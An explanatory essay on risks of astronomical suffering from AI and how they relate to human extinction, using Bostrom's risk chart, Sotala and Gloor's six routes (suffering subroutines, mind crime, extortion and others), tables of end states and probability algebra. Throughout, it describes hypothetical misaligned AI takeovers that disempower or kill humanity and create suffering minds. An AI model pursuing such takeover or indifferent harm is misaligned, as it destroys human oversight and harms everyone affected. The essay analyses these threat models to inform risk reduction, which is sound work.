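# How risks of astronomical suffering from AI depend on survival and relate to extinction risks

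## What extinction, survival and astronomical suffering mean

People discussing where advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead tend to focus on two outcomes, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which humanity survives and the future is good, perhaps extraordinarily good. They give much less attention to a third, in which someone or something survives and the future contains far more suffering than all of Earth's history so far. Researchers call this risk a suffering risk, or s-risk.

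It is easy to find press coverage that presents AI's future as either extinction or abundance. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...*, contrasts warnings of human extinction with Elon Musk's forecast of an abundance so great that money stops mattering. Royle reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that the future goes "really, really badly" at 25%. These may not be estimates of the same outcome, because the future could go really badly with everyone still alive, a possibility that the two-way picture leaves out.

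Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that, on the current course, superintelligence will "(with high probability) kill all of us and destroy the future". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best human minds at practically every intellectual task. Their prediction appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

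MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a stricter version called Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some very high value, and nothing anyone does can move the outcome outside those two clusters. They reject it partly because a permanent world dictator could make the future anything from maximally bad to maximally good, depending on what the dictator wanted, and partly because rival groups might divide up space and use their shares very differently.

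Both of Dichotomy's clusters lie at zero or above. MacAskill and Assadi also describe a future well below zero, "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources go to supporting a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. They find it fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, so there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be. If badness does scale this way, someone facing the smaller hell should gamble on a painless end to everything only when the chance of getting the tenfold hell instead is below one in ten.

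### Bostrom's definition and his chart

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as a threat that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition does not require anyone to die. Of Bostrom's four classes, only the first, "bangs", consists of sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into anything more advanced. A "shriek" is an advanced civilization that realizes only a narrow band of what would be desirable, and a "whimper" is one that gradually loses the things people value.

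One of the bangs is a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom imagines someone asking it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing that person in the process. This kind of failure is now called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended.

In 2002, Bostrom charted risks by scope and intensity to show how existential risks differ from others. Scope is the number of people at risk, which can be one person, a local group, or all of humanity and its successors. Intensity, called severity in later versions of the chart, is how badly the outcome affects each of them. The 2002 chart divided intensity into endurable harms, which people can recover from or cope with, and terminal harms, which kill people or cripple their lives for good. At the local level, a recession is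 endurable and a genocide is terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

Bostrom's 2013 version of the chart also included a "hellish" severity, but no concrete outcome stood under it. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, took this to imply that extinction was still the worst thing on the chart. They filled the empty column:

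| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Extinction risks | Global hellscape |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death | Extended torture followed by death |

Sotala and Gloor argue for the extra column by starting with individuals, many of whom think some fates are worse than death. They cite a survey of severely ill hospital patients in which a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were judging these conditions in advance, and Sotala and Gloor grant that people may feel differently once they live with them. But they point out that in countries with legal euthanasia, some people in very bad health do choose to die. This is decent evidence that a person can find their own life worse than death. Applying the same idea to a civilization is an analogy,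 and it is not evidence of how likely a global hellscape is.

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that calling extinction a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than being extinct. If it were worse, extinction would not belong on his list of disasters.

The hellish column has not become standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, reproduces a version of the chart whose top severity is "crushing". That level covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life, so painless extinction and endless torture fall in the same column. The chapter discusses suffering risks in a note marked optional.

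### Suffering risks and the three kinds of outcome

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk as one whose bad outcome would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. The future might hold enough minds for suffering to reach that scale. Sotala and Gloor quote a published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of them lived in hellish conditions, that would be 10^19 minds, roughly 150 million times the number of animals that people slaughtered for food in 2012, which was about 68 billion.

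Populations of that size would consist mostly of minds running on computers, so the figure matters only if such minds can suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes whether they can as philosophically controversial. *S-risks*, a 2017 talk from the same research group (then called the Foundational Research Institute), says more confidently that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle. If those views are wrong, astronomical suffering would require enormous numbers of living creatures, which is harder to bring about but conceivable if a civilization spread wildlife to other planets.

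Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of bad outcome, and a future can be more than one of them at once:

- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, some fraction of the population at some point in time suffers hellishly, and the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a **net suffering outcome**, people with mostly unhappy lives at some point outnumber people with mostly happy ones.
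- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, the unhappy outnumber the happy even after one counts everybody who will ever live.

To compare such futures, they use a deliberately simple scoring rule that gives +1 to a predominantly happy life, 0 to never existing, and −1 to a predominantly unhappy life. A toy example shows how the three differ. Suppose that Earth's whole history had held just 10 miserable lives, that the future consists of two generations of 100,000 people each, and that every miserable life is hellish.

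| Future | First generation | Second generation | Total score | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99,000 happy, 1,000 miserable | 99,000 happy, 1,000 miserable | +196,000 | Astronomical |
| B | 40,000 happy, 60,000 miserable | 90,000 happy, 10,000 miserable | +60,000 | Astronomical, net |
| C | 40,000 happy, 60,000 miserable | 40,000 happy, 60,000 miserable | −40,000 | Astronomical, net, pan-generational net |

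In Future A, 99 people out of 100 are happy. Almost anyone would rather be born into one of its generations than into most of human history. Yet each generation contains a hundred times as much misery as the entire past did. A mostly happy future can therefore contain astronomical suffering simply because it is big.

The scoring is crude because it gives −1 both to a life barely worse than nothing and to a life of torture. If the unhappy people in Future C were only mildly unhappy, C could contain less suffering than A and still score far worse. Similarly, a net suffering outcome in a small population does not realize a suffering risk, because the total suffering is not astronomical.

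How much these differences matter depends on one's ethics. Sotala and Gloor write that classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, might accept A or even B for the sake of so many happy lives, but would want to avoid C under all circumstances. Downside-focused views in practice prioritize preventing bad outcomes over creating good ones. For people who hold them, the suffering of the 1,000 in Future A may matter more than the happiness of the 99,000.

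That disagreement also makes it unclear whether suffering risks are a kind of existential risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk introduces them as one and then qualifies the claim. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential. To them, no existential catastrophe would have occurred, even though a suffering risk had come true on a vast scale.

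The written version of the talk opens with a rival definition, which compares suffering with the amount already expected in the future instead of the amount in Earth's past. The two definitions can give opposite answers. If forecasters already expected a million miserable lives, the 2,000 in Future A would be negligible by comparison. But if the comparison is with the past, almost any civilization spread across many stars passes the threshold unless it keeps suffering extremely rare. The comparison with the past is easier to apply because it needs no forecast, and "suffering risk" most often has that sense. However, it covers both a mostly good galactic civilization and a galactic torture camp, so a probability of "an s-risk" alone doesn't show which one someone has in mind.

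### Extinction, takeover, disempowerment and value extinction

Human extinction is the death of every human, though the AI systems that killed everyone might carry on for billions of years. AI takeover means that misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, whether or not they leave humans alive. Disempowerment means that humans are alive but have permanently lost control of the future. It could happen without a takeover if people handed over control voluntarily and were then unable to get it back.

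Sotala and Gloor add the term "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity may survive, but an AI runs the world according to values that all present-day humans would consider worthless.

These events can occur together or separately. An engineered pandemic could cause human extinction without an AI takeover. MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* the way people conserve giant pandas. In that scenario, takeover, disempowerment and value extinction occur without human extinction. They conclude that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

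Greaves (2023) gives the argument for "not sufficient" in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. If AI replaced humans as the dominant kind of being on Earth, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors were intelligent and could have good lives. Even an AI that felt nothing might create great numbers of other beings who lived well. Greaves makes this point about good lives, but it applies equally to bad ones, since an AI that outlived humanity could also fill the future with beings who lived terribly.

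The term "value extinction" can mislead because it suggests a future that is neither good nor bad, with nothing conscious in it. The future would not be neutral if it contained minds that suffer, and an AI with no interest in human values has no particular reason to avoid creating them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide likewise says that AI agents that permanently disempower humans may cause astronomical suffering.

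"Survival" is similarly ambiguous. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, "Surviving" means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, a forum post about the same framework, explains that if a valueless superintelligence disempowers humanity, humanity has not "Survived", even if every human is still alive. Anyone who treats the probability of "Surviving" in this sense as the probability that people stay alive will therefore underestimate the chance that people stay alive. Analysis of astronomical suffering needs the literal sense of survival, because the risk depends a good deal on who is still physically there.

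### The question of who survives

Astronomical suffering requires beings that can suffer. It usually also requires a powerful agent, meaning a human group or an AI system able to direct resources on a very large scale, whether the suffering comes from careless computing, deliberate cruelty or threats between rivals. The main exception is the suffering of wild animals. The risk of astronomical suffering therefore depends heavily on who remains, and in particular on whether the powerful agent has to be human.

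If astronomical suffering requires human survival, extinction would rule it out, and preventing extinction would keep it possible. If an AI could cause such suffering just as well after killing everyone, extinction would offer no protection, and a single disaster could bring both. If astronomical suffering were equally likely whether humans lived or died, the two risks would be unrelated, and preventing one would not change the probability of the other. Their probabilities can simply be added to get the chance of either only if no future contains both.

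Sotala and Gloor note that some measures might make extinction more likely and astronomical suffering less likely, or the reverse, and that people with different values will disagree about whether to take them. They prefer measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other, or that reduce both, since everyone has reason to support those. Finding such measures requires knowing, for each way astronomical suffering could come about, who would have to be alive to cause it.

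## Who has to survive for each route to suffering

The death of every human would not end all experience if it left animals alive, or an AI able to create minds that suffer. Human extinction therefore would not necessarily prevent astronomical suffering. Grey and Segerie instead treat extinction and suffering risks as opposites, where extinction risks "eliminate experience entirely" and suffering risks fill the future with terrible experiences.

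### Three readings of survival and four end states

People who ask whether humanity will "survive" AI may mean that the human species lives on in whatever condition, that humans keep control of their future, or only that some powerful agent, human or AI, persists.

People who think about the very long term often count it as survival even when only an AI is left. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which "we" survive. The opening post, *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*, defined "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under that definition, it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill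 and other special guests*, added that a world with many AI systems but no consciousness should still count as extinct.

That makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the future contains anything of value. It is less useful for someone worried about suffering, who needs to know whether a powerful agent survives, conscious or not. An unconscious AI could still run an economy full of conscious workers.

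Combining the three readings gives four end states:

| End state | Are humans alive? | Are humans in control? | Is there a powerful agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans alive under AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI without humans | No | No | Yes |
| No powerful agent left | Perhaps a few | No | No |

Human control includes both democracies and dictatorships that run on obedient AI. Humans living under AI control might be prosperous or imprisoned. In a world with no powerful agent left, usually everyone has died, but there could also be scattered survivors who never rebuild an industrial civilization. A collapse from which people recover does not count as an end state. Some futures don't fit a single row, such as one where humans and independent AI systems divide the solar system.

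Human extinction rules out both human control and humans living under AI. It leaves either an AI that might reshape whole star systems or nobody who could.

### Six routes and the agents they need

Sotala and Gloor describe six main routes to astronomical suffering:

| Route | How the suffering comes about | Agent it needs | Where it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | An AI builds robots or subagents that feel pain, because pain is an efficient way to guide their behavior. | Any powerful agent that puts its goals ahead of their suffering | Any end state with a powerful agent |
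| Mind crime | Someone runs simulations detailed enough to contain sentient minds, perhaps to study psychology or evolution, and mistreats those minds. | Any powerful agent with a use for such simulations | Any end state with a powerful agent |
| Flawed realization of human values | An AI's goals come close to human values but contain a flaw that makes the result terrible. Another name for this is a near miss. | An AI that humans built and almost aligned | Humans alive under AI; AI without humans |
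| Competitive dystopia | Rivals sacrifice what they value so as not to lose to each other, and miserable workers turn out to be the most productive. | Several competing agents, human or AI, and nobody able to stop the race | Any end state with a powerful agent |
| Cruelty | Someone uses advanced technology to hurt others for pleasure or as punishment. | Humans with such motives, or an AI that shares or serves them | Mainly human control and humans alive under AI |
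| Extortion | One agent creates suffering, or threatens to, in order to make another give way. | Two powerful agents, at least one of which cares about the threatened harm | Any end state with a powerful agent |

All six routes need a powerful agent, but none strictly needs living humans. Cruelty comes closest to needing them. In one of Sotala and Gloor's examples, the creators of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some people used their territory for widespread cruelty. If those people had died first, the suffering would happen only if the AI had picked up their motives.

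Flawed realization requires that people first get a large part of their values into an AI, because an AI with wholly alien goals cannot narrowly miss human ones. After that, it can happen whether or not humans survive.

An agent that cares about others' welfare could also cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor consider a superintelligence with the goals of a classical utilitarian. Bostrom once estimated that 10^14 potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling space. An AI that took this figure literally might send out construction robots that suffer rather than take the time to design painless ones.

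*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the routes by motive instead. Incidental suffering is a byproduct of pursuing some other goal, and agential suffering is harm that someone intends. A third category, natural suffering, covers cases like wild animals, where no powerful agent is involved. Incidental suffering requires only that the agent not care enough, and an AI with almost any goal could meet that condition. Cruelty requires a much more particular psychology, which is known to exist in humans. So if an AI killed everyone, the best-documented source of sadism would be gone, but the AI could still cause suffering through indifference.

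Baumann also warns that the known examples together may make up only a small fraction of the risk, and some routes not yet described may work only while people are alive. Still, the six routes in the table give good reason to doubt that human extinction by itself protects against astronomical suffering.

### Suffering by action, and why the type of catastrophe matters

There is an argument that it does protect. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor divides suffering risks into those "by action" and those "by omission". In a suffering risk by action, human activity creates astronomical suffering that would not otherwise have existed. In a suffering risk by omission, the suffering arises anyway and humans fail to prevent it.

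Gloor reasons that human extinction would make space settlement much less likely, and that without space settlement there are no suffering risks by action. Suffering by omission could remain, but the observable universe looks empty, so there is probably not much of it to prevent. Only a civilization firmly guided by compassionate values could prevent it anyway, and Gloor thinks achieving that is arguably unlikely. He infers that people with downside-focused views have more to lose than to gain from space settlement.

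In a note he allows one exception, a civilization that stays on Earth and uses all the energy it can get to run suffering digital minds. But he defines suffering risks by comparison with the amount of suffering expected in the future. He adds that running such minds around every reachable star would be so much worse that the Earthbound case might not count as a suffering risk.

The exception looks bigger if we compare future suffering with the suffering in Earth's past. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. If a star can support 10^25 minds, an estimate Sotala and Gloor quote, and the number of minds scales with energy, then the sunlight that reaches Earth could support about 5 × 10^15 minds, more than half a million times today's human population. Whether their suffering would exceed all the suffering in Earth's history depends on how many of them suffer and which past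 animals one counts. It could plausibly do so, so "no space settlement, no suffering risk" is a good rule of thumb but has at least one exception.

Whether human extinction prevents space settlement depends on what killed the humans, as Gloor himself points out. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would set technology back, perhaps permanently, while a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI would drive it "all the way up". The AI would probably settle space to get more energy and raw material, which help with almost any ambitious goal. Gloor therefore holds that failing to prevent an AI catastrophe often also means failing to prevent astronomical suffering.

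A pandemic that killed everyone would close all six routes in the table, at least for a very long time, because no powerful agent would remain. An AI that killed everyone would itself be a powerful agent, so any of the six routes might remain open.

The dividing line is whether the disaster leaves behind AI systems that can keep themselves going and expand, not simply whether AI was involved. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a pathogen that killed everyone, including the people who kept the data centers running, the aftermath would be that of a pandemic.

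### How likely is it that nobody reaches the stars?

MacAskill took this reasoning further in May 2026, in the comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). (Longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future.) He thinks that in essentially every case where AI disempowers humanity, the AI still spreads into space. In his view, safety work therefore affects who guides the long-term future but has little effect on whether there is one, so it is not about preventing extinction in the relevant sense. He also expects the human species to survive most such takeovers, but his argument about space does not depend on this.

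He thinks that even if a biological disaster killed every human, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while Earth remained habitable. He estimates a less than 1% chance that some event before 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one meaningfully changes the long-term value of Earth-originating civilization. He says the second figure would be lower if it covered only events whose effects people could predict, but not by enough to change the comparison.

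Both figures are quick judgments, and MacAskill shows no calculation for either. The above-50% figure includes changes for the better, so it is not an estimate of how likely a terrible future is. The below-1% figure is more directly relevant to suffering. If he is right, the one kind of extinction that reliably prevents astronomical suffering is very unlikely, and a powerful agent will almost certainly exist eventually.

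His estimates have varied. In Tremlett's symposium 14 months earlier, he had given 1% to 5% for nearly the same event, described as a disaster that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no technological intelligence evolves again and life dies out within a billion years or so. At the same symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance of Earth-originating intelligent life going extinct this century at much less than 1%. He reasoned that surviving AI systems count as intelligent life, and he struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that even AI systems would not survive.

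In the same discussion Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on superintelligence, put the chance of extinction at about 90%. His estimate differs from MacAskill's partly because they classify outcomes differently. Colbourn doubts that AI systems would count as life and thinks they probably wouldn't matter morally, so he counts it as extinction if a misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere. They also disagree about how likely such an event is. But even if Colbourn is right about both, a superintelligence would still exist after the extinction he predicts, so his forecast offers no more safety from suffering than MacAskill's.

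The biological part of MacAskill's estimate is easier to dispute. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, one reader asked whether the estimate accounted for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. The same reader noted that technologies invented in the next 75 years could make it much easier to destroy the world. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher who took part in the symposium, doubts that evolution would produce another species with a technological culture that builds on itself over generations. He suggests that an engineered pandemic might be the key way Earth-originating intelligent life could end.

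A little algebra shows how much rests on this. Let *p* be the probability that a disaster kills every human and leaves no AI, and *r* the probability that another technological species later evolves and goes to space. The probability that nobody from Earth ever does so because of the disaster is then

*p* × (1 − *r*).

If *p* were 3%, a figure invented for illustration, an *r* of 80% would give 0.6%, which fits MacAskill's estimate of below 1%, but an *r* of 10% would give 2.7%, which is too high. Someone who shares Mogensen's doubts can therefore accept MacAskill's estimate only if they think such disasters are very rare to begin with.

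### Hutchinson's case that extinction is special

Hutchinson wrote her post because this shift away from extinction puzzled her. She thinks it is extremely hard to affect the far future predictably, because the effects of most actions fade within years, and almost all do over centuries or millennia. Extinction looks like the clear exception, an example of what longtermists call a lock-in event. Later generations can repeal a law or overthrow a government, but they will never exist if humanity dies out first. On this view, knowing that something is very likely to shape the future this century isn't enough to know how to influence it predictably.

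She has doubts about her own argument. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, but advanced AI might make rulers immortal, perhaps by copying their minds into computers. Preventing extinction isn't guaranteed to have lasting effects either, because humans might die out a few decades later anyway. She is now inclined to give risks that don't involve extinction somewhat more priority than she used to, but she worries that she is partly just following the mood of her community.

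Ben Millwood develops the second doubt in a reply to Hutchinson. Preventing extinction now matters enormously for the far future only if the risk is high today and later becomes permanently low. Most people who expect this point to space settlement, since no single disaster could then reach everyone. But if settlement makes the species that safe, it might also protect the settlers' ideas and social structures. This seems to me the best reply to Hutchinson's argument, since the event that secures permanent survival could also make a cruel system permanent, though it doesn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely. MacAskill told the symposium that he thinks lock-in of institutions or of power this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

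The permanence of extinction matters most for suffering when the disaster leaves no powerful agent, because suffering then cannot arise by these routes for tens of millions of years, if ever. If an AI kills everyone, the absence of humans is just as permanent, but we can infer very little from it about how much suffering the AI will create. Hutchinson herself remarks that the strongest arguments for suffering risks seem to concern AI alignment rather than humans holding power.

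### Wild animals and the extinction of humans, animals or all life

Suffering can also continue, or begin again, without any agent surviving the disaster. Wild animals are the most obvious case. Baumann points out that they make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth and face hunger, disease, injury and predators whether or not humans exist.

However, Earth's animals alone probably could not produce suffering on an astronomical scale. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* dates multicellular life to about 600 million years ago and says that, on the most optimistic estimate, the swelling Sun will make Earth as hot as Venus in about a billion years. If wild animals suffered at the same average rate throughout, their future suffering would be less than twice their suffering so far. That would be enormous, but it would not vastly exceed Earth's past suffering or meet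 Baumann's threshold, which requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

Wildlife on many planets would pass the threshold for astronomical suffering. If that wildlife already exists, human extinction neither causes nor prevents its suffering. If people spread wildlife by making other planets habitable, Baumann counts the result as incidental suffering, which requires a powerful agent. Hutchinson would be surprised if settlers reproduced wild-animal suffering as it exists on Earth.

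What happens to animals also depends on how much dies. The word "extinction" can cover three quite different events:

| What dies out | Wild-animal suffering on Earth | Chance of a later technological species |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | Continues | Highest, especially if other primates survive |
| All animals | Stops unless animals evolve again | Low |
| All life | Stops | Close to none, since life itself would have to begin again |

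If all animals died, there might be too little time for a new technological species to evolve. A billion years ago life on Earth consisted of microbes, so microbes took about as long to evolve into humans as the most optimistic estimate of the time remaining. If only humans died, much less evolution would be needed. One commenter on the debate week announcement guesses that other primates would develop an intelligent civilization in roughly 10 to 100 million years.

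Such a civilization could build its own AI and settle space, which would make every route in the earlier table possible again. It could be kinder or crueler than humanity. The extinction of humans alone may therefore only postpone astronomical suffering, and the more confident someone is that intelligence would evolve again, the less they should expect human extinction to prevent that suffering.

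Matthew Rendall, who also replied to Hutchinson, argues that if most wild animals have lives worse than nothing, the worst case could be one in which only humans die, because humans may be the only species that could ever help them. He is far from sure that most wild animals' lives are that bad. He thinks a misaligned AI would have a good chance of eradicating all sentient life, which could make a pandemic worse than an AI catastrophe for someone worried about wild animals. That comparison leaves out any minds the AI itself creates. The AI could end all animal suffering by ending all life on Earth, and then cause far more suffering in its computers.

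### Aliens, and suffering that nobody is left to prevent

If nobody from Earth settles space, aliens might. Michael St Jules, another participant in the symposium, lists ways humanity's descendants could affect aliens. They could take resources the aliens would otherwise have used, they could help the aliens, or the two could harm each other, for example through conflict. Human extinction would prevent all of these effects, good and bad, but not the suffering that aliens might cause among themselves.

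The commenter who made the guess about primates ranks six outcomes from best to worst: human control in various forms, human extinction with other primates left, an Earth with no life and no AI, a misaligned AI takeover, an Earth with no life in a universe with no aliens, and suffering risks. The commenter prefers a lifeless Earth without AI to a takeover because, in the case they describe, aliens have about an even chance of being able to settle most of the region that Earth could have reached, and those aliens share more of the commenter's preferences than the AI does.

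Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would rank these outcomes differently. The commenter puts a lifeless Earth in a universe without aliens second from the bottom, but it is the only outcome that leaves nobody who could suffer or cause suffering.

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that counting suffering caused by alien civilizations makes humanity's expected effect on suffering risks "double-tailed", meaning it could be very bad or very good. In the good cases, which are the reverse of Gloor's suffering by omission, a surviving humanity, or an AI that shared its better values, might stop suffering that would otherwise continue. Gloor gives the example of a well-aligned superintelligence that trades with AIs in other parts of the universe and bargains for them to cause less suffering.

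How much this matters depends largely on whether the universe is as empty as it looks. If it is, there is nobody elsewhere to rescue and no alien civilization to cause harm, so a disaster that leaves no powerful agent on Earth would prevent astronomical suffering. If aliens are common, such a disaster prevents less suffering and may destroy a possible rescuer. Gloor and Baumann both take the lack of any sign of alien life as evidence that the universe is empty. It is stronger evidence against civilizations that have visibly spread through space than against planets full of animals, which would be much harder to detect.

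Extinction would make it impossible for people to prevent any natural suffering, but survival doesn't guarantee that they would, because survivors would have to care enough to act. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that natural suffering could reach an astronomical scale if future civilizations don't prioritize reducing it, much as people today leave wild animals to suffer.

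## How the probabilities of extinction and suffering combine

Suppose, for illustration, that human extinction has a 20% chance and astronomical suffering a 6% chance. The chance that at least one of them happens is then between 20% and 26%. It is 26% if no future contains both, and 20% if astronomical suffering happens only in futures where humans have died out. The chance is presumably in between, because surviving humans could cause such suffering, and so could an AI that had killed everyone.

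### Exclusive, independent and correlated risks

Write *E* for human extinction and *S* for astronomical suffering. The chance of at least one of them is

P(*E* or *S*) = P(*E*) + P(*S*) − P(*E* and *S*).

Without the last term, futures that contain both would count twice. The usual words for how two risks relate are claims about the size of that term:

| Relation | Condition | P(*E* and *S*) in the example | P(*E* or *S*) in the example |
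|---|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | P(*E* and *S*) = 0 | 0% | 26% |
| Anticorrelated | P(*E* and *S*) < P(*E*) × P(*S*) | Below 1.2% | Above 24.8% |
| Independent | P(*E* and *S*) = P(*E*) × P(*S*) | 1.2% | 24.8% |
| Positively correlated | P(*E* and *S*) > P(*E*) × P(*S*) | Above 1.2%, at most 6% | Below 24.8%, at least 20% |

Suppose someone learns that every human has died. If extinction and astronomical suffering are independent, this doesn't change the probability of astronomical suffering, so P(*S* given *E*) = P(*S*). If they are anticorrelated, it lowers that probability. If they are mutually exclusive, it lowers the probability to zero, so exclusivity is the most extreme kind of anticorrelation. In everyday speech, "separate risks" can mean either exclusive or independent, but two events that each have some chance of happening can't be both. For example, heads and tails on a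 single coin toss are exclusive but not independent, because learning that the coin landed heads rules out tails.

"Disjunctive" is a word for something else, namely that one outcome can come about in several ways. Sotala uses it this way in a book chapter on catastrophic AI risk, where any one of several failures could lead to disaster. A conjunctive disaster, by contrast, happens only if several conditions hold together. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that a disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as each of its possible causes, and a conjunctive one at most as likely as each of its conditions. Real disasters can mix the two. For routes *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, any of which would be enough, the full limits are

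largest P(*R*ₖ) ≤ P(at least one route) ≤ P(*R*₁) + … + P(*R*ₙ).

The gap between those limits can be wide, and calling the routes "disjunctive" doesn't narrow it, because disjunctive routes can be exclusive, independent or correlated. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) emphasize this point about AI catastrophes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Misalignment, misuse, careless organizations and competition can each lead to a catastrophe, but competition can also weaken safeguards, and misuse can involve an AI that acts on its own.

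### A sum over the four end states

Every future ends with humans in control, with humans alive under AI, with AI and no humans, or with no powerful agent left. Give each end state *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, the probability that the future ends there, and a suffering rate *s*ᵢ, the probability of astronomical suffering if it does. Then

P(*S*) = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄.

This holds whether or not the events are independent. It only requires every future to fall into exactly one end state, so a future that mixes two end states needs either a rule that assigns it to one of them or its own row.

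Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk similarly. They multiply the chance of an AI catastrophe by the chance that it leads to a permanent existential outcome, and add the chance of reaching such an outcome without any catastrophe, for instance because people gradually hand over control. They warn that dropping the second term means assuming it is zero. They also note that the two branches can be mutually exclusive even if their causes interact. Likewise, a future has only one of the four end states, but a single reckless company could make several of them more likely.

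Here is the sum with invented numbers:

| End state | Weight | Suffering rate | Contribution to P(*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Humans alive under AI | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| AI without humans | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.012 |
| No powerful agent left | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.062 |

The total risk of astronomical suffering is 6.2%. Almost half of it comes from human control, so someone who worried only about AI takeover would overlook that part. Of the three states with a powerful agent, human control is the least likely to lead to astronomical suffering, but it is by far the most likely to occur.

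To compare suffering with extinction, count the whole "no powerful agent left" state as extinction, ignoring the possibility of scattered survivors. Extinction then has a probability of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, and

P(*S* given extinction) = 0.012 / 0.20 = 6.0%

P(*S* given human survival) = 0.050 / 0.80 = 6.25%.

In this example, astronomical suffering is almost independent of human extinction, even though it is impossible once no powerful agent is left. Human extinction includes cases where a powerful agent remains, in which the probability of astronomical suffering is 8%, and cases where none does, in which it is 0%. The weighted average of the two happens to be close to the probability if humans survive.

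That near-independence is sensitive to the rate assumed for AI without humans. If that rate were 0.01 instead of 0.08, the probability of suffering given extinction would fall from 6% to 0.75%, and the two risks would be strongly anticorrelated. So two people who accept the same reasoning can disagree about whether extinction makes suffering less likely, because they expect different things from an AI that has outlived humanity.

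### Moving probability from one end state to another

Most actions that affect these risks make one end state less likely and another more likely. If an action moves probability *d* from state *i* to state *j* and leaves the suffering rates alone, the first state's contribution falls by *d* × *s*ᵢ and the second's rises by *d* × *s*ⱼ. The total therefore changes by

*d* × (*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ).

With the invented rates above, moving one percentage point has these effects:

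| From | To | Change in extinction risk (points) | Change in suffering risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No powerful agent left | Human control | −1 | +0.05 |
| AI without humans | Human control | −1 | −0.03 |
| AI without humans | Humans alive under AI | −1 | +0.02 |
| Humans alive under AI | Human control | 0 | −0.05 |
| No powerful agent left | AI without humans | 0 | +0.08 |

The first three moves reduce extinction risk by the same amount, but one reduces suffering risk and two increase it. The fourth does not change extinction risk, yet it reduces suffering more than any of the others. The last might happen if AI systems could run power stations and chip factories without people, since a pandemic that killed everyone would then leave a powerful agent behind.

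The direction of the second move's effect is the easiest to dispute. The move reduces suffering risk only because the example gives AI without humans a higher suffering rate than human control. If the rate for AI without humans were 0.01, the move would add 0.04 points of suffering risk instead of removing 0.03. If it were 0.05, the same as for human control, the move would not change suffering risk.

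The weights don't appear in the formula. To work out whether a given move raises or lowers the suffering risk, someone only needs to judge which of the two end states has the higher suffering rate. They don't need to know how likely an AI takeover is, and even a very precise estimate of that probability wouldn't help them find the direction of the change.

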